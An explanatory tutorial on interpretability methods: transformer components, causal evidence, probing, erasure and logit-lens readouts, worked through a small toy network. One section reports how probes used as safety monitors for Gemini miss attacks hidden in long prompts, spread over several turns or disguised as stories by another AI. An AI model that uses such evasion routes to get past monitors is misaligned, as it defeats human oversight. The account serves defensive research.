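# Matching Research Questions to Interpretability Methods

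## What an interpretability question asks for

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Engineers choose a language model's architecture and training procedure, but training sets its billions of parameters, and no document explains what they do. Researchers therefore record the trained model's internal states, change some of them and compare the outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this work, places the methods on a spectrum from correlation to causation. Tests of behaviour show what a model does, probing and attribution show where relevant information sits, and mechanistic analysis shows how the computation produces the behaviour.

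These methods produce different kinds of measurement, and a measurement that works well for one question can be useless for another. Choosing a method therefore starts with the question, and stating it requires a few terms.

### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For example, the name "Dursley" may enter the model as the three tokens "D", "urs" and "ley".

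Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, lay out the computation from there. The model looks up each token in a table, the embedding matrix, and gets a vector of d numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of *layers*. Each layer has an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and both add their output to the vector they received:

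vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

The *residual stream* is the running vector at each token position. Each layer only adds to it, so its value at any depth is the original embedding plus everything the attention modules and MLPs have added so far. This makes transformers convenient to study because the computation can be split into separate contributions. The split is slightly idealised, since models also rescale the vector between steps (layer normalisation). For a fixed input, Barez and colleagues treat that rescaling as roughly a change in the weight of each contribution.

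An *activation* is the vector that the model computes at a given layer and token position. A *component* is a part of the model that researchers can study separately, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a neuron.

*Attention heads* move information between token positions. Each layer has several, which work in parallel. A head computes a "query" vector at the current position, and a "key" and a "value" vector at that position and every earlier one. It takes the inner product of the query with each key, divides by the square root of the head's dimension, and converts the results into positive weights that sum to one. It then averages the values using those weights and multiplies the result by another matrix to produce its output. In an example from Rai and colleagues, the text contains "Mr Dursley" and later reaches "Mr D". One head has already stored, at the position of "urs", the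 information that the previous token was "D". A second head matches the new "D" to that information and raises the score of "urs" as the next token.

*MLPs* work on each position separately. An MLP multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a new vector, usually a much longer one, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to d numbers. The entries of the middle vector are the MLP's *neurons*. Newer models vary this design. Llama 3 uses gated MLPs, and DeepSeek-V3 divides its MLPs into "experts".

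After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*, and a softmax function turns them into probabilities. Experimenters often track the difference between two logits, such as the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome", because it measures in a single number how strongly the model favours one answer over the other.

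The last term is *direction*. An activation with d entries is a point in d-dimensional space, and a direction is a line in that space along which a concept may vary. The inner product of the activation and a vector along that line measures how far the activation lies in that direction. Researchers look for directions because many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, which often makes single neurons poor units of analysis. One proposed explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. In the residual stream, there is also no reason to expect a concept to line up with one entry, because nothing in the computation singles out individual entries. It is uncertain how widely the idea that concepts correspond to directions applies. Barez and colleagues regard it as an approximation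 that holds in some settings, citing concepts that spread over several interacting subspaces and computations that depend on nonlinear steps.

### Six questions that sound alike

Suppose a chat model refuses to help with a burglary, and someone asks what is going on inside it. That question could mean any of the following.

1. Is the information present?
2. Does the model use it?
3. Where does the effect arise?
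4. How does the model compute the output?
5. Is this the only account?
6. Can anyone predict or change the behaviour?

If a small classifier, given activations from layer 12, can tell refused prompts from answered ones with high accuracy, then refusal is *decodable* from layer 12. This answers the first question but leaves the second open. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that an earlier layer may encode some other concept that influences both the activations at layer 12 and the refusal. Perhaps the model detects the word "burglary" early on, and that signal reaches layer 12 by one route and the refusal by another. Layer 12 will then track refusal even if only the other route affects it. Recording more activations of the same kind will not show whether layer 12 contributes to refusal. Testing that requires changing layer 12 and seeing whether the refusals change.

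If they do, the location is still vague, because a layer holds many components and the effect may come from one head or from dozens of parts together. A successful search can also stop too early. For example, Barez and colleagues mention the finding that a particular MLP retrieves a fact about Paris. The experiment identifies a real causal path but doesn't show what else contributes.

Knowing where an effect arises also differs from knowing how the model produces it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, revisited a published analysis of how Pythia 70M, a small open language model, continues a numbered list. The analysis had traced the behaviour to a unit in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but its diagram showed nothing feeding into that unit, which left the unit's activation unexplained. Mueller reran the analysis with that activation as the thing to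 explain and found the missing steps. Units in the first layer detected particular numbers, units in the next detected runs of numbers in any order, and units after that detected increasing runs. The original search had missed these units because it kept only those that visibly changed the final output.

The fifth question is the one researchers most easily forget, because a good result feels like the only one. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that pushes a model towards or away from refusing. Barez and colleagues point out that this finding does not show that the direction is the only internal structure behind refusal, or that it fully describes refusal.

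Explaining, predicting and controlling a model's behaviour are separate goals, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another. A classifier may predict refusals without giving anyone a way to cause them, and adding a vector may cause refusals without anyone understanding why. Even a correct, causally tested mechanism may be a poor place to intervene, since an edit can have side effects or fail to carry over to another setting. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets different standards of success for different goals. An explanation of behaviour must be one that people can understand. A ready-made hypothesis passes its test if altering one part of the proposed mechanism changes the model's behaviour as the hypothesis predicts. Editing a model requires neither, only good performance on the task with little disturbance elsewhere.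 Researchers disagree about which goal the field should put first.

### Estimands and identifiability

These questions are easy to confuse in everyday wording, so Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state an *estimand*, the exact quantity that would answer the question if one could measure it perfectly. An *estimator* is the procedure that approximates this quantity from data. For the classifier at layer 12, the estimand is how well refusal can be predicted from the activation. For "does the model use it?", the estimand is how much the refusal rate changes when the activation changes. Even a precise measurement of the first estimand may provide no information about the second.

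A well-stated estimand may still be impossible to determine. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, define *identifiability* as whether the available data, observational or interventional, determine a unique answer to the query. Joshi and colleagues add the notion of an *equivalence class*, a set of hypotheses that no available experiment can tell apart. Often the evidence shows which class is correct but not which hypothesis within it.

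Their example is a pair of iron filings, one magnetised and one not. You can't find the difference by looking at the filings, lifting them or weighing them, no matter how many times you try, but you can find it immediately with a magnet. Similarly, what an interpretability researcher can establish depends on the kinds of interaction available, and collecting more data from the wrong kind does not help.

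Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that "Validation is not identification." A validation score measures the effect of an intervention. Identification requires a reason to attribute that effect to one mechanism and no other, and the reason always rests on assumptions. For experiments that replace activations, Lin and Liu list three: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, the replacement does not activate dormant parallel circuits, and the output metric reflects the property of interest. A high score does not show that any of the three holds. Lin and Liu ask researchers to state their assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if it failed. They do not ask for proof of every assumption, which would be infeasible in a large model.

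### Three rungs of causal evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort estimands using the *causal ladder* of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The ladder has three rungs, and evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. Below, x stands for the prompt, h for an activation and y for the output, which here is refusal or compliance.

**Association** concerns how variables are related when nobody intervenes. Two variables h and y are associated if knowing h improves the prediction of y, that is, if p(y | h) ≠ p(y). A positive result supports a claim such as "refusal is decodable from this layer."

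**Intervention** concerns what happens when an experimenter sets h to a chosen value h′, which Pearl writes as do(h := h′), and lets the rest of the computation run. The experimenter compares p(y | do(h := h′)) with the ordinary refusal rate. A difference justifies the claim that changing this activation changes refusal under the conditions tested.

**Counterfactual** evidence concerns one particular run. If a model complied with a harmful prompt x₀, the question is whether it would have refused x₀ had h been different. The answer supports a claim about that forward pass, and extending the claim to other prompts takes further argument.

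The upper two rungs are easy to confuse because both involve changing something. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) distinguishes interventions, which describe effects across a population, from counterfactuals, which explain an individual case. Pearl's procedure for a counterfactual is to infer from the observed run the background conditions that produced it, make the change, and then compute the outcome with those conditions held fixed.

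The six questions do not map neatly onto the three rungs. For the refusal example they come out roughly as follows.

| Question | Quantity to measure | Evidence it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Is the information present? | Accuracy of predicting refusal from the activation, on new prompts | Association |
| Does the model use it? | Change in refusal rate when the relevant part of the activation changes | Intervention |
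| Where does the effect arise? | The same change, component by component | Intervention |
| How does the model compute the output? | Agreement between a proposed mechanism and the model, including when someone alters its parts | Intervention, plus a hypothesis about structure |
| Is this the only account? | Whether any rival account fits the same measurements | Assumptions or experiments that exclude the rivals |
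| Can anyone predict or change the behaviour? | Accuracy of forecasts on new prompts, or refusal rate after an edit together with its side effects | Association for forecasts, intervention for edits |

The fifth row differs from the others. Moving up the ladder does not establish uniqueness, because two mechanisms can respond identically to every intervention that anyone has tried.

### Where necessity belongs

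In causal findings, a component is *sufficient* if restoring its activation restores the behaviour, and *necessary* if the behaviour fails when its normal activation is removed or replaced. Joshi and colleagues stress that a sufficient component need not be necessary, since another pathway may be able to produce the same behaviour.

Authors disagree about which rung necessity belongs to. Barez and colleagues define it through ablation, removing a component's contribution and observing the result. In a 2024 guide that Joshi and colleagues cite with approval, Heimersheim and Nanda test it by putting activations from an altered prompt into a normal run. Both procedures are interventions, so this usage in effect places necessity on the second rung.

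Joshi and colleagues place it on the third. They argue that calling a component necessary means claiming that the output for a specific input would have been different without it, which requires a model of what stays fixed. An average over many prompts does not provide that. If an ablation raises a score by one point on half the prompts and lowers it by one point on the rest, the average effect is zero even though every output depended on the component.

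A strong reply is that counterfactuals are hard in medicine because nobody can rerun a patient's life, but a neural network can run the same prompt again. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, treat a transformer as a causal model in which the external inputs fully determine every internal value. Mueller concludes that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks because researchers can observe and set every node. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) goes further for simple MLP networks and claims to carry out Pearl's three steps exactly, by changing the input and running it through the unchanged network.

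The reply seems right for a claim about one activation on one recorded prompt. The prompt and the weights are the background conditions, so nothing remains to be inferred, and rerunning the model with the component ablated gives the counterfactual answer. (If the model samples its words at random, the rerun must reuse the same random draws.) The objection still applies in two other situations. The first is when the claim is about a concept, such as "the model would have complied had it not recognised the danger". No line of the program corresponds to recognising the danger, so somebody has to supply and defend a translation into activations. The second is when "held fixed" could mean more than one thing. After an ablation, later components normally recompute their outputs from the altered stream, but an experimenter can instead freeze them at their recorded values. The two procedures can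 lead to different conclusions about whether the component was necessary. Joshi and colleagues themselves say it is an open problem when replacing an activation in a transformer amounts to a true counterfactual.

The choice of rung determines whether an average ablation effect justifies calling a component "necessary". The safest course when using the word is to specify the prompts tested, the replacement value, and whether later components were free to respond or frozen.

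### A network small enough to check by hand

In a real model nobody knows the right answers beforehand, which makes it hard to judge a method by its results. Mueller recommends building toy models that contain redundant causes on purpose. The one used here has two inputs, a concept c and an unrelated bit e, and each takes the value +1 or −1. Three hidden units copy them:

h1 = c  
h2 = c  
h3 = e

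A later unit, the backup, combines the first two:

b = h2(1 − |h1|)

The output adds everything up:

y = h1 + b + 0.5·h3

Together, the values (h1, h2, h3) represent an activation, and y represents a logit. There are no tokens or attention heads.

When c = e = +1, all three hidden units equal 1. The bracket in the backup unit is 1 − |1| = 0, so b = 0, and the output is 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5. The other inputs work the same way.

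| c | e | h1 | h2 | h3 | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1.5 |

The unit h2 holds a perfect copy of c but normally has no effect on the output. Its only path to y runs through b, and b is zero on every row because |h1| is always 1. Setting h1 to 0 would make the bracket 1 and b equal to h2, so h2 is a backup that acts only when h1 is missing.

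Philosophers call this *preemption*, and Mueller explains it with two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock had no effect, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown. Similarly, researchers have found attention heads in language models that take over when others fail, and McGrath and colleagues describe the same kind of self-repair as the Hydra effect. Mueller noted in 2024 that a related case, in which two causes, each sufficient on its own, act at the same time, had not yet been observed in a large language model.

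A simpler network with no h2 and no b, whose output is c + 0.5·e, gives the same y as the toy network on all four rows. The two networks therefore belong to one equivalence class when the only evidence is their inputs and outputs. Each method will run on the toy network in turn, and the five equations above give the correct answers for checking its results.

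## Probing: what information can be read from activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations while the model's weights stay fixed. Researchers use probes to answer the first of the six questions, whether the activations contain a given piece of information.

### Training a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether refusal is decodable from layer 12. She collects several hundred prompts and labels each one z = 1 if the model refuses and z = 0 if it complies. She runs the model on every prompt and stores the activation h at layer 12, often at the last token, where attention can have gathered information from the whole prompt. Then she fits a logistic regression:

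p(z = 1 | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

The vector w holds one weight for each entry of h, b is a single number, and σ turns the sum into a probability. Fitting means choosing the w and b that minimise the average *cross-entropy* over the training prompts:

−[z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)]

This loss is small when the probe gives the correct label a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The fitted w is a direction in activation space, and the probe predicts refusal when an activation lies far enough along it. Finally, the researcher scores the probe on prompts held out from training.

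A probe's accuracy is easy to inflate by accident. If the same noun appears in training and test prompts, the probe may have learned only the noun. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore kept most prompts that shared a noun or a pair of names on the same side of the train/test split. Unbalanced labels can also make accuracy misleading. If one label covers 86% of the data, a probe with 93% accuracy is only seven percentage points better than always guessing that label.

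The estimand is decodability. Written out, it is the best accuracy that any probe f in a chosen class F can reach on a chosen distribution D of inputs x and labels z:

max over f in F of P[f(h(x)) = z], with (x, z) drawn from D

"Refusal is decodable from layer 12" is therefore short for "a linear probe can predict refusal from layer 12 on prompts like these". Changing the class of probes or the set of prompts changes what is being measured. Joshi and colleagues add that the result does not justify saying that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model represents refusal there.

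### What the toy network shows

The toy network has only four possible inputs, so a probe can train on all of them. Since h1 and h2 both equal c, a probe that receives only one of them predicts c perfectly.

The two units affect the output differently. When c = e = +1, the output is 1.5. Changing h1 to −1 lowers it to −0.5, while changing h2 to −1 leaves it at 1.5. No probe can detect this difference, because probes are trained on recorded activations and the recordings of h1 and h2 are identical. Even when a standard regularised logistic regression is trained on the whole activation, it puts equal weight on h1 and h2, so its weights don't show which unit the network relies on.

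Real models also contain information that their outputs do not reflect. He et al. studied an early training checkpoint of Pythia-1B, a small open model. After "The keys to the cabinet", it assigned a higher probability to "is" than to "are". Yet linear probes could already decode whether the subject of such sentences was singular or plural.

Low accuracy is just as easy to misread. For the property "c and e have the same sign", the best logistic regression on (h1, h2, h3) sets every weight to zero and gives each of the four inputs a probability of 50%. A probe that can multiply h1 by h3 classifies all four correctly, so the information is present. A failed probe shows only that this kind of probe, with this training data, could not extract the property. Later layers of a model are nonlinear and may extract it easily.

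### Controls for a high score

A probe may score highly because of its own power, the model's architecture, the wording of the prompts or the quirks of one dataset, and each possibility needs a separate control.

A powerful probe can learn a task by memorising it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the *control task* to measure this, using part-of-speech tagging in ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. For the control, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the probe to predict these tags instead. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3%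 and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's high accuracy on real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo, since it could predict random tags nearly as well. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy on real tags.

Selectivity also depends on the activations, not just the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that activations can contain the information needed to predict random labels. Activations usually encode which word is present, and the word determines its random tag. Hewitt and Liang's results fit this objection. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher tagging accuracy than its second but lower selectivity, which they thought might be because word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Selectivity is therefore best used to compare probes on the same activations.

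The control should also match the shortcut available to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. Early states succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. One control therefore gave every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control. The average margin in AUROC (the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one) was 0.284 for probes on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for those on Qwen 2.5 7B.

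**Untrained models.** A probe on an untrained network can beat guessing, because even random weights preserve a good deal of information about the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore uses a statistical test to compare probes on a trained model with probes on randomly weighted copies. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues trained probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words, and from 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model clearly beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, since much of it is already readable from the token embeddings, but the test doesn't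 show that training put it there.

**Surface text.** A prompt's words alone are often enough to predict its label. Training a similar classifier on the text shows whether activations add anything. For unsafe prompts, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) fits the same kind of logistic regression as its probes to weighted counts of words, word pairs and short character sequences. The comparison is most informative on prompts whose wording suggests the wrong label. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 such prompts to test probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B reached 79.1%, against about 62% for the stronger text classifiers. The probes evidently used information that those classifiers missed, though a better text classifier might narrow the gap.

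Probes for harmful prompts did much worse in *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The probes scored above 98% on familiar datasets, but naive Bayes classifiers that counted short runs of words mostly scored above 95%. The researchers then made harmful prompts harmless while keeping their form, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled most of them harmful. When the researchers paraphrased the harmless prompts to remove phrasing typical of harmful prompts, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%.

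**New distributions.** Held-out prompts from the training datasets share those datasets' quirks, so a dataset collected by someone else is a stronger test. Wang and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3.1-70B with one harmful and one harmless dataset. It scored 99.4% on held-out prompts from the same pair, but 0.5% on HarmBench, which contains only harmful prompts, so it labelled almost all of them harmless. Some of this failure could come from a badly placed threshold rather than a useless direction, and accuracy at a fixed threshold cannot distinguish the two.

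Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learned instruction formats and trigger words rather than harmfulness. Their evidence supports this for the probes they trained, but it does not show that the activations lack information about harmfulness. If harm and phrasing always occur together in the training data, a probe can classify that data correctly from phrasing alone.

### From presence to use

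A probe that passes all these controls still shows only that information is present. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) deletes the information to test whether the model uses it. If BERT relies on parts of speech to predict words, erasing part-of-speech information from its activations should make its predictions worse.

Their procedure starts with a linear probe for the property. It then removes the probe's direction w from every activation:

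h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

Removing one probe's direction may leave the property readable along another, so *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) keeps training linear probes and removing their directions until no linear probe does noticeably better than guessing the most common label. The cleaned activations then go back into the model, which predicts words as usual.

Any damage to the activations might hurt the predictions, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions as a control. In a second control, they gave the true labels back as extra inputs, retrained the later layers, and checked whether performance recovered. Erasing coarse part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy in predicting words from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. A probe identified where phrases began with 85% accuracy, against 59%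 for guessing, but erasing this information left word-prediction accuracy at 94.2%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had no clear relation to how much erasure reduced word-prediction accuracy.

These experiments examined the end of the network, and the researchers suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries earlier. They also assume that a model cannot use a property that a probe cannot decode. This assumption is reasonable near the output, where little computation remains, but the example of c and e having the same sign shows that it is not reasonable in early layers.

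A more serious problem is that INLP can remove too much information. To erase dependency labels, which mark each word's grammatical role, it removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the experiments and added two methods that remove fewer dimensions. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between that label's average activation and the average for all other labels. LEACE is a projection that provably removes all linear information about a concept. Unmodified BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly. The table gives its accuracy after each kind of erasure, with the result of removing the same number of random directions in brackets.

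| Method | Dependency labels | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

For dependency labels and fine parts of speech, removing random directions did more damage than INLP, so those INLP results are not evidence that the model uses these properties. The other two methods did more damage than random removal in every column, but their effects are much smaller. Erasing dependency labels with them lowers performance by 7 to 15 points, compared with 85 with INLP. Any claim about how much a model uses a property therefore needs to specify the erasure method.

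The best layer for reading a property may not be the layer where it has the most effect. *LEACE* (2023) found that the effect of erasing part-of-speech information was concentrated in layer 11, although linear probes read this information best in earlier layers.

On the toy network, erasure gives the right answer if it is applied to the whole activation. The probe for c finds the direction (1, 1, 0), and removing that direction turns (1, 1, 1) into (0, 0, 1). The output falls from 1.5 to 0.5, which shows that the network uses c. The test does not show which of the two copies of c caused the drop.

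### Completeness and selectivity

Instead of erasing a property, an experimenter can change its value, for example from singular to plural. Either way the edit should fully change the property and leave everything else alone. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call these two aims *completeness* and *selectivity*. (This selectivity has nothing to do with Hewitt and Liang's.)

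*Validation probes*, trained on separate data, measure both completeness and selectivity. If an edit is meant to make a subject plural, completeness is one minus the distance between the validation probe's prediction after the edit and certainty that the subject is plural. If the edit is meant to erase number instead, the target is an even split between singular and plural, and a scaling factor keeps the score between 0 and 1. Selectivity is one minus the scaled change in the prediction for another property, here the number of a distracting noun such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys". *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, 2CS / (C + S), which is low whenever either is low.

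In BERT's last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity, giving a reliability of 0.46. AlterRep, which uses the same kind of probe directions but pushes activations to the opposite value, scored 1.00 for completeness, 0.72 for selectivity and 0.83 for reliability. Gradient methods based on nonlinear probes had high completeness, between 0.73 and 0.89, but selectivity of only about 0.4. But they were the more reliable methods in layers 1 to 9. No method was reliable in every layer, and making an edit stronger eventually damaged other properties.

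Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure does badly because it may produce activations that no input would produce, and that neither the model nor the validation probe was trained on. A sentence with "boys" in place of "boy" is ordinary English, but no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural.

The validation probes also measure only decodability. Suppose a validation probe for the toy network reads c from h2. Flipping h2 alone then counts as a complete edit, but the output does not change, so the experimenter wrongly concludes that the network ignores c. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, raise a similar worry, that a probe's boundary may not match the way the model encodes the property. Their method edits without a probe, moving the activation along the gradient that raises "are" relative to "is". It achieved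 higher reliability than earlier methods on Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M. But an edit chosen to change the verb will do so whether or not the model normally uses the subject's number to produce the verb, so the method is better suited to controlling the output than to testing what the model uses.

Lin and Liu list three assumptions that combining probing with ablation requires: that the concept sits in a small part of the activation, that the edit removes the concept completely, and that the change in behaviour reflects that concept. Completeness scores bear only on the second assumption, so the other two need separate arguments.

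### Probes as monitors

Some applications need only accurate predictions. For example, a company that uses a probe to catch dangerous requests doesn't need to know whether the model uses the information the probe reads, so decodability is the right estimand. The remaining difficulty is that real users send prompts unlike those in the training set, and some try to evade detection.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Because Gemini computes its activations anyway, running a probe on them costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having another language model read the prompt. Distinguishing attacks from legitimate security work is difficult, so the training data included harmless questions that look suspicious, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax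 breach happened.

The simplest design scores every token with a linear probe and averages the scores over all n tokens in the prompt:

f = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

Averaging works badly when a short harmful request sits inside a very long prompt. If ten of 1,000 tokens score +5 and the rest score −0.1, the average is about −0.05, which looks harmless. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that passes each activation through a small neural network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and keeps the highest. In this example, the window containing the request scores +5, no matter how much harmless text surrounds it.

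The probes were trained on short prompts and tested on several kinds of new data, including prompts up to about a million tokens long. Each probe's alarm threshold was chosen on separate validation data, with a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as heavily as a missed attack because real attacks are rare.

| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Missed, attacks in long prompts | Missed, multi-turn attacks | Missed, attacks disguised by AI | Weighted error |
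|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 0.5% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe | 1.23% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.7% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

The linear probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt, but the selected probe caught 97% of them from the same model's activations, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect them. Taking a maximum isn't enough to make a probe reliable, since another probe that used maxima caught every long attack but also raised false alarms on 82% of ordinary long prompts. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, with a weighted error of 2.38%, but at 22 times the training cost.

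A probe can also work with a language model in a *cascade*. The probe classifies the prompts with very high or very low scores and passes the uncertain ones to the language model. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. The work informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

The probes remain weak against deliberate evasion. The last column of misses in the table covers attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories. The selected probe missed 42% of them, only slightly fewer than the plain linear probe. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

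## The logit lens and other readouts of intermediate layers

The *logit lens*, introduced in 2020, passes an activation from an intermediate layer directly to the model's own output layer, skipping the layers in between. Unlike training a probe, this doesn't require labelled examples or deciding in advance what to look for.

### Reading a state with the output layer

Let h be the residual stream at some layer and token position. The lens computes

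softmax(W_U · LN(h))

Here LN is the model's final layer normalisation, and W_U is the *unembedding matrix*, which normally turns the last residual stream into logits. W_U has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the inner product of its row with the normalised activation. The lens is therefore a large set of linear readouts whose directions come from the model itself rather than from a trained probe that could have memorised the labels. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared the logit lens with probes and two other methods and noted that only the logit lens needs no training data.

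Researchers usually apply the lens at every layer and put the top tokens in a table, with one row per layer and one column per token position. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model reading the sequence A B C A B. The token C might enter the top 20 at layer 6, rise in rank over the next few layers and rank first at the last layer.

The estimand is what the output layer would predict from this state if the model skipped all the later layers. This is different from whether the model has settled on an answer, so the table should not be read as a record of that process. An example from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference. The paper used the lens to find out when a model settles on an answer, reading off the probability of the correct answer's token after each step of the model's written reasoning. On one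 maths problem, Qwen2.5-14B wrote out an inequality showing that an expression was at least 16, and the lens gave the answer a probability of 0.00. At the next step the model wrote that the minimum value was 16, and the probability was 1.00. The probability rose when the model stated its answer, although it had already written out the inference in the previous step.

Like high probe accuracy, a high lens reading does not show that later layers use what was found. Researchers can also apply the lens to the output of a single attention head, but a head that looks important this way may have little causal effect. Bhalla and colleagues showed that lens directions can influence a model. They raised the score of a word such as "coffee", converted the altered scores back into an activation, and let the model continue. On ten simple topics, this changed the text more reliably than the same kind of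 edit with probes or sparse autoencoders. The result is evidence that editing the activation affects the output, but it does not show that the model was using those directions before the edit.

### Why early layers can look empty

The top tokens in the early rows of the table are often noise. This may be because the model has not yet computed its next token, although the state contains plenty of other information, such as whether the subject is plural. Early layers may also store information along directions that W_U does not read, and later layers then convert it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls this *representational drift* and reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. On one passage, the lens produced nothing interpretable from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

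Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared activations for the same word in two contexts, such as "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief". In all three models they tested, the two activations differed most in the middle layers and then became somewhat more alike. The lens predictions differed most in the final layers. Someone with only the lens table would place the distinction too late. (Some of the pairs are poor tests of meaning. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the model processes "bank" before "river", so its state at "bank" cannot yet reflect which kind of bank it is. But the gap between the two measures does not depend on this.)

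The *tuned lens* tries to correct for drift by translating each layer's activations before the output layer reads them:

softmax(W_U · LN(A h + v))

Each layer has its own matrix A and vector v, trained to minimise the KL divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) between the model's final output and the lens's prediction. This makes early layers more readable, but it also makes the tuned lens a kind of probe, with the model's final output as the label. Training can lower the loss by using anything in an early state that correlates with that output, whether or not later layers use it.

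A model might find the capital of the country that contains the Louvre by first retrieving "France" and then "Paris". Training rewards the tuned lens for showing "Paris" even at the layer where the model has retrieved only "France". Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does.

A newer alternative, the *Jacobian lens*, replaces the trained translation with an average derivative. It estimates how a small change in the current state would change the final-layer states at this and later positions, and from that, which tokens the state tends to promote. It works best in the middle of the network, roughly 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. It still displays single tokens, so "photo" could be the start of "photoperiodism" or of another word.

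### The toy network

In the toy network, the backup unit b plays the part of a later layer. A direct readout skips it and applies the output's remaining weights, (1, 0, 0.5), to the hidden units:

(1, 0, 0.5) · (h1, h2, h3) = h1 + 0.5·h3

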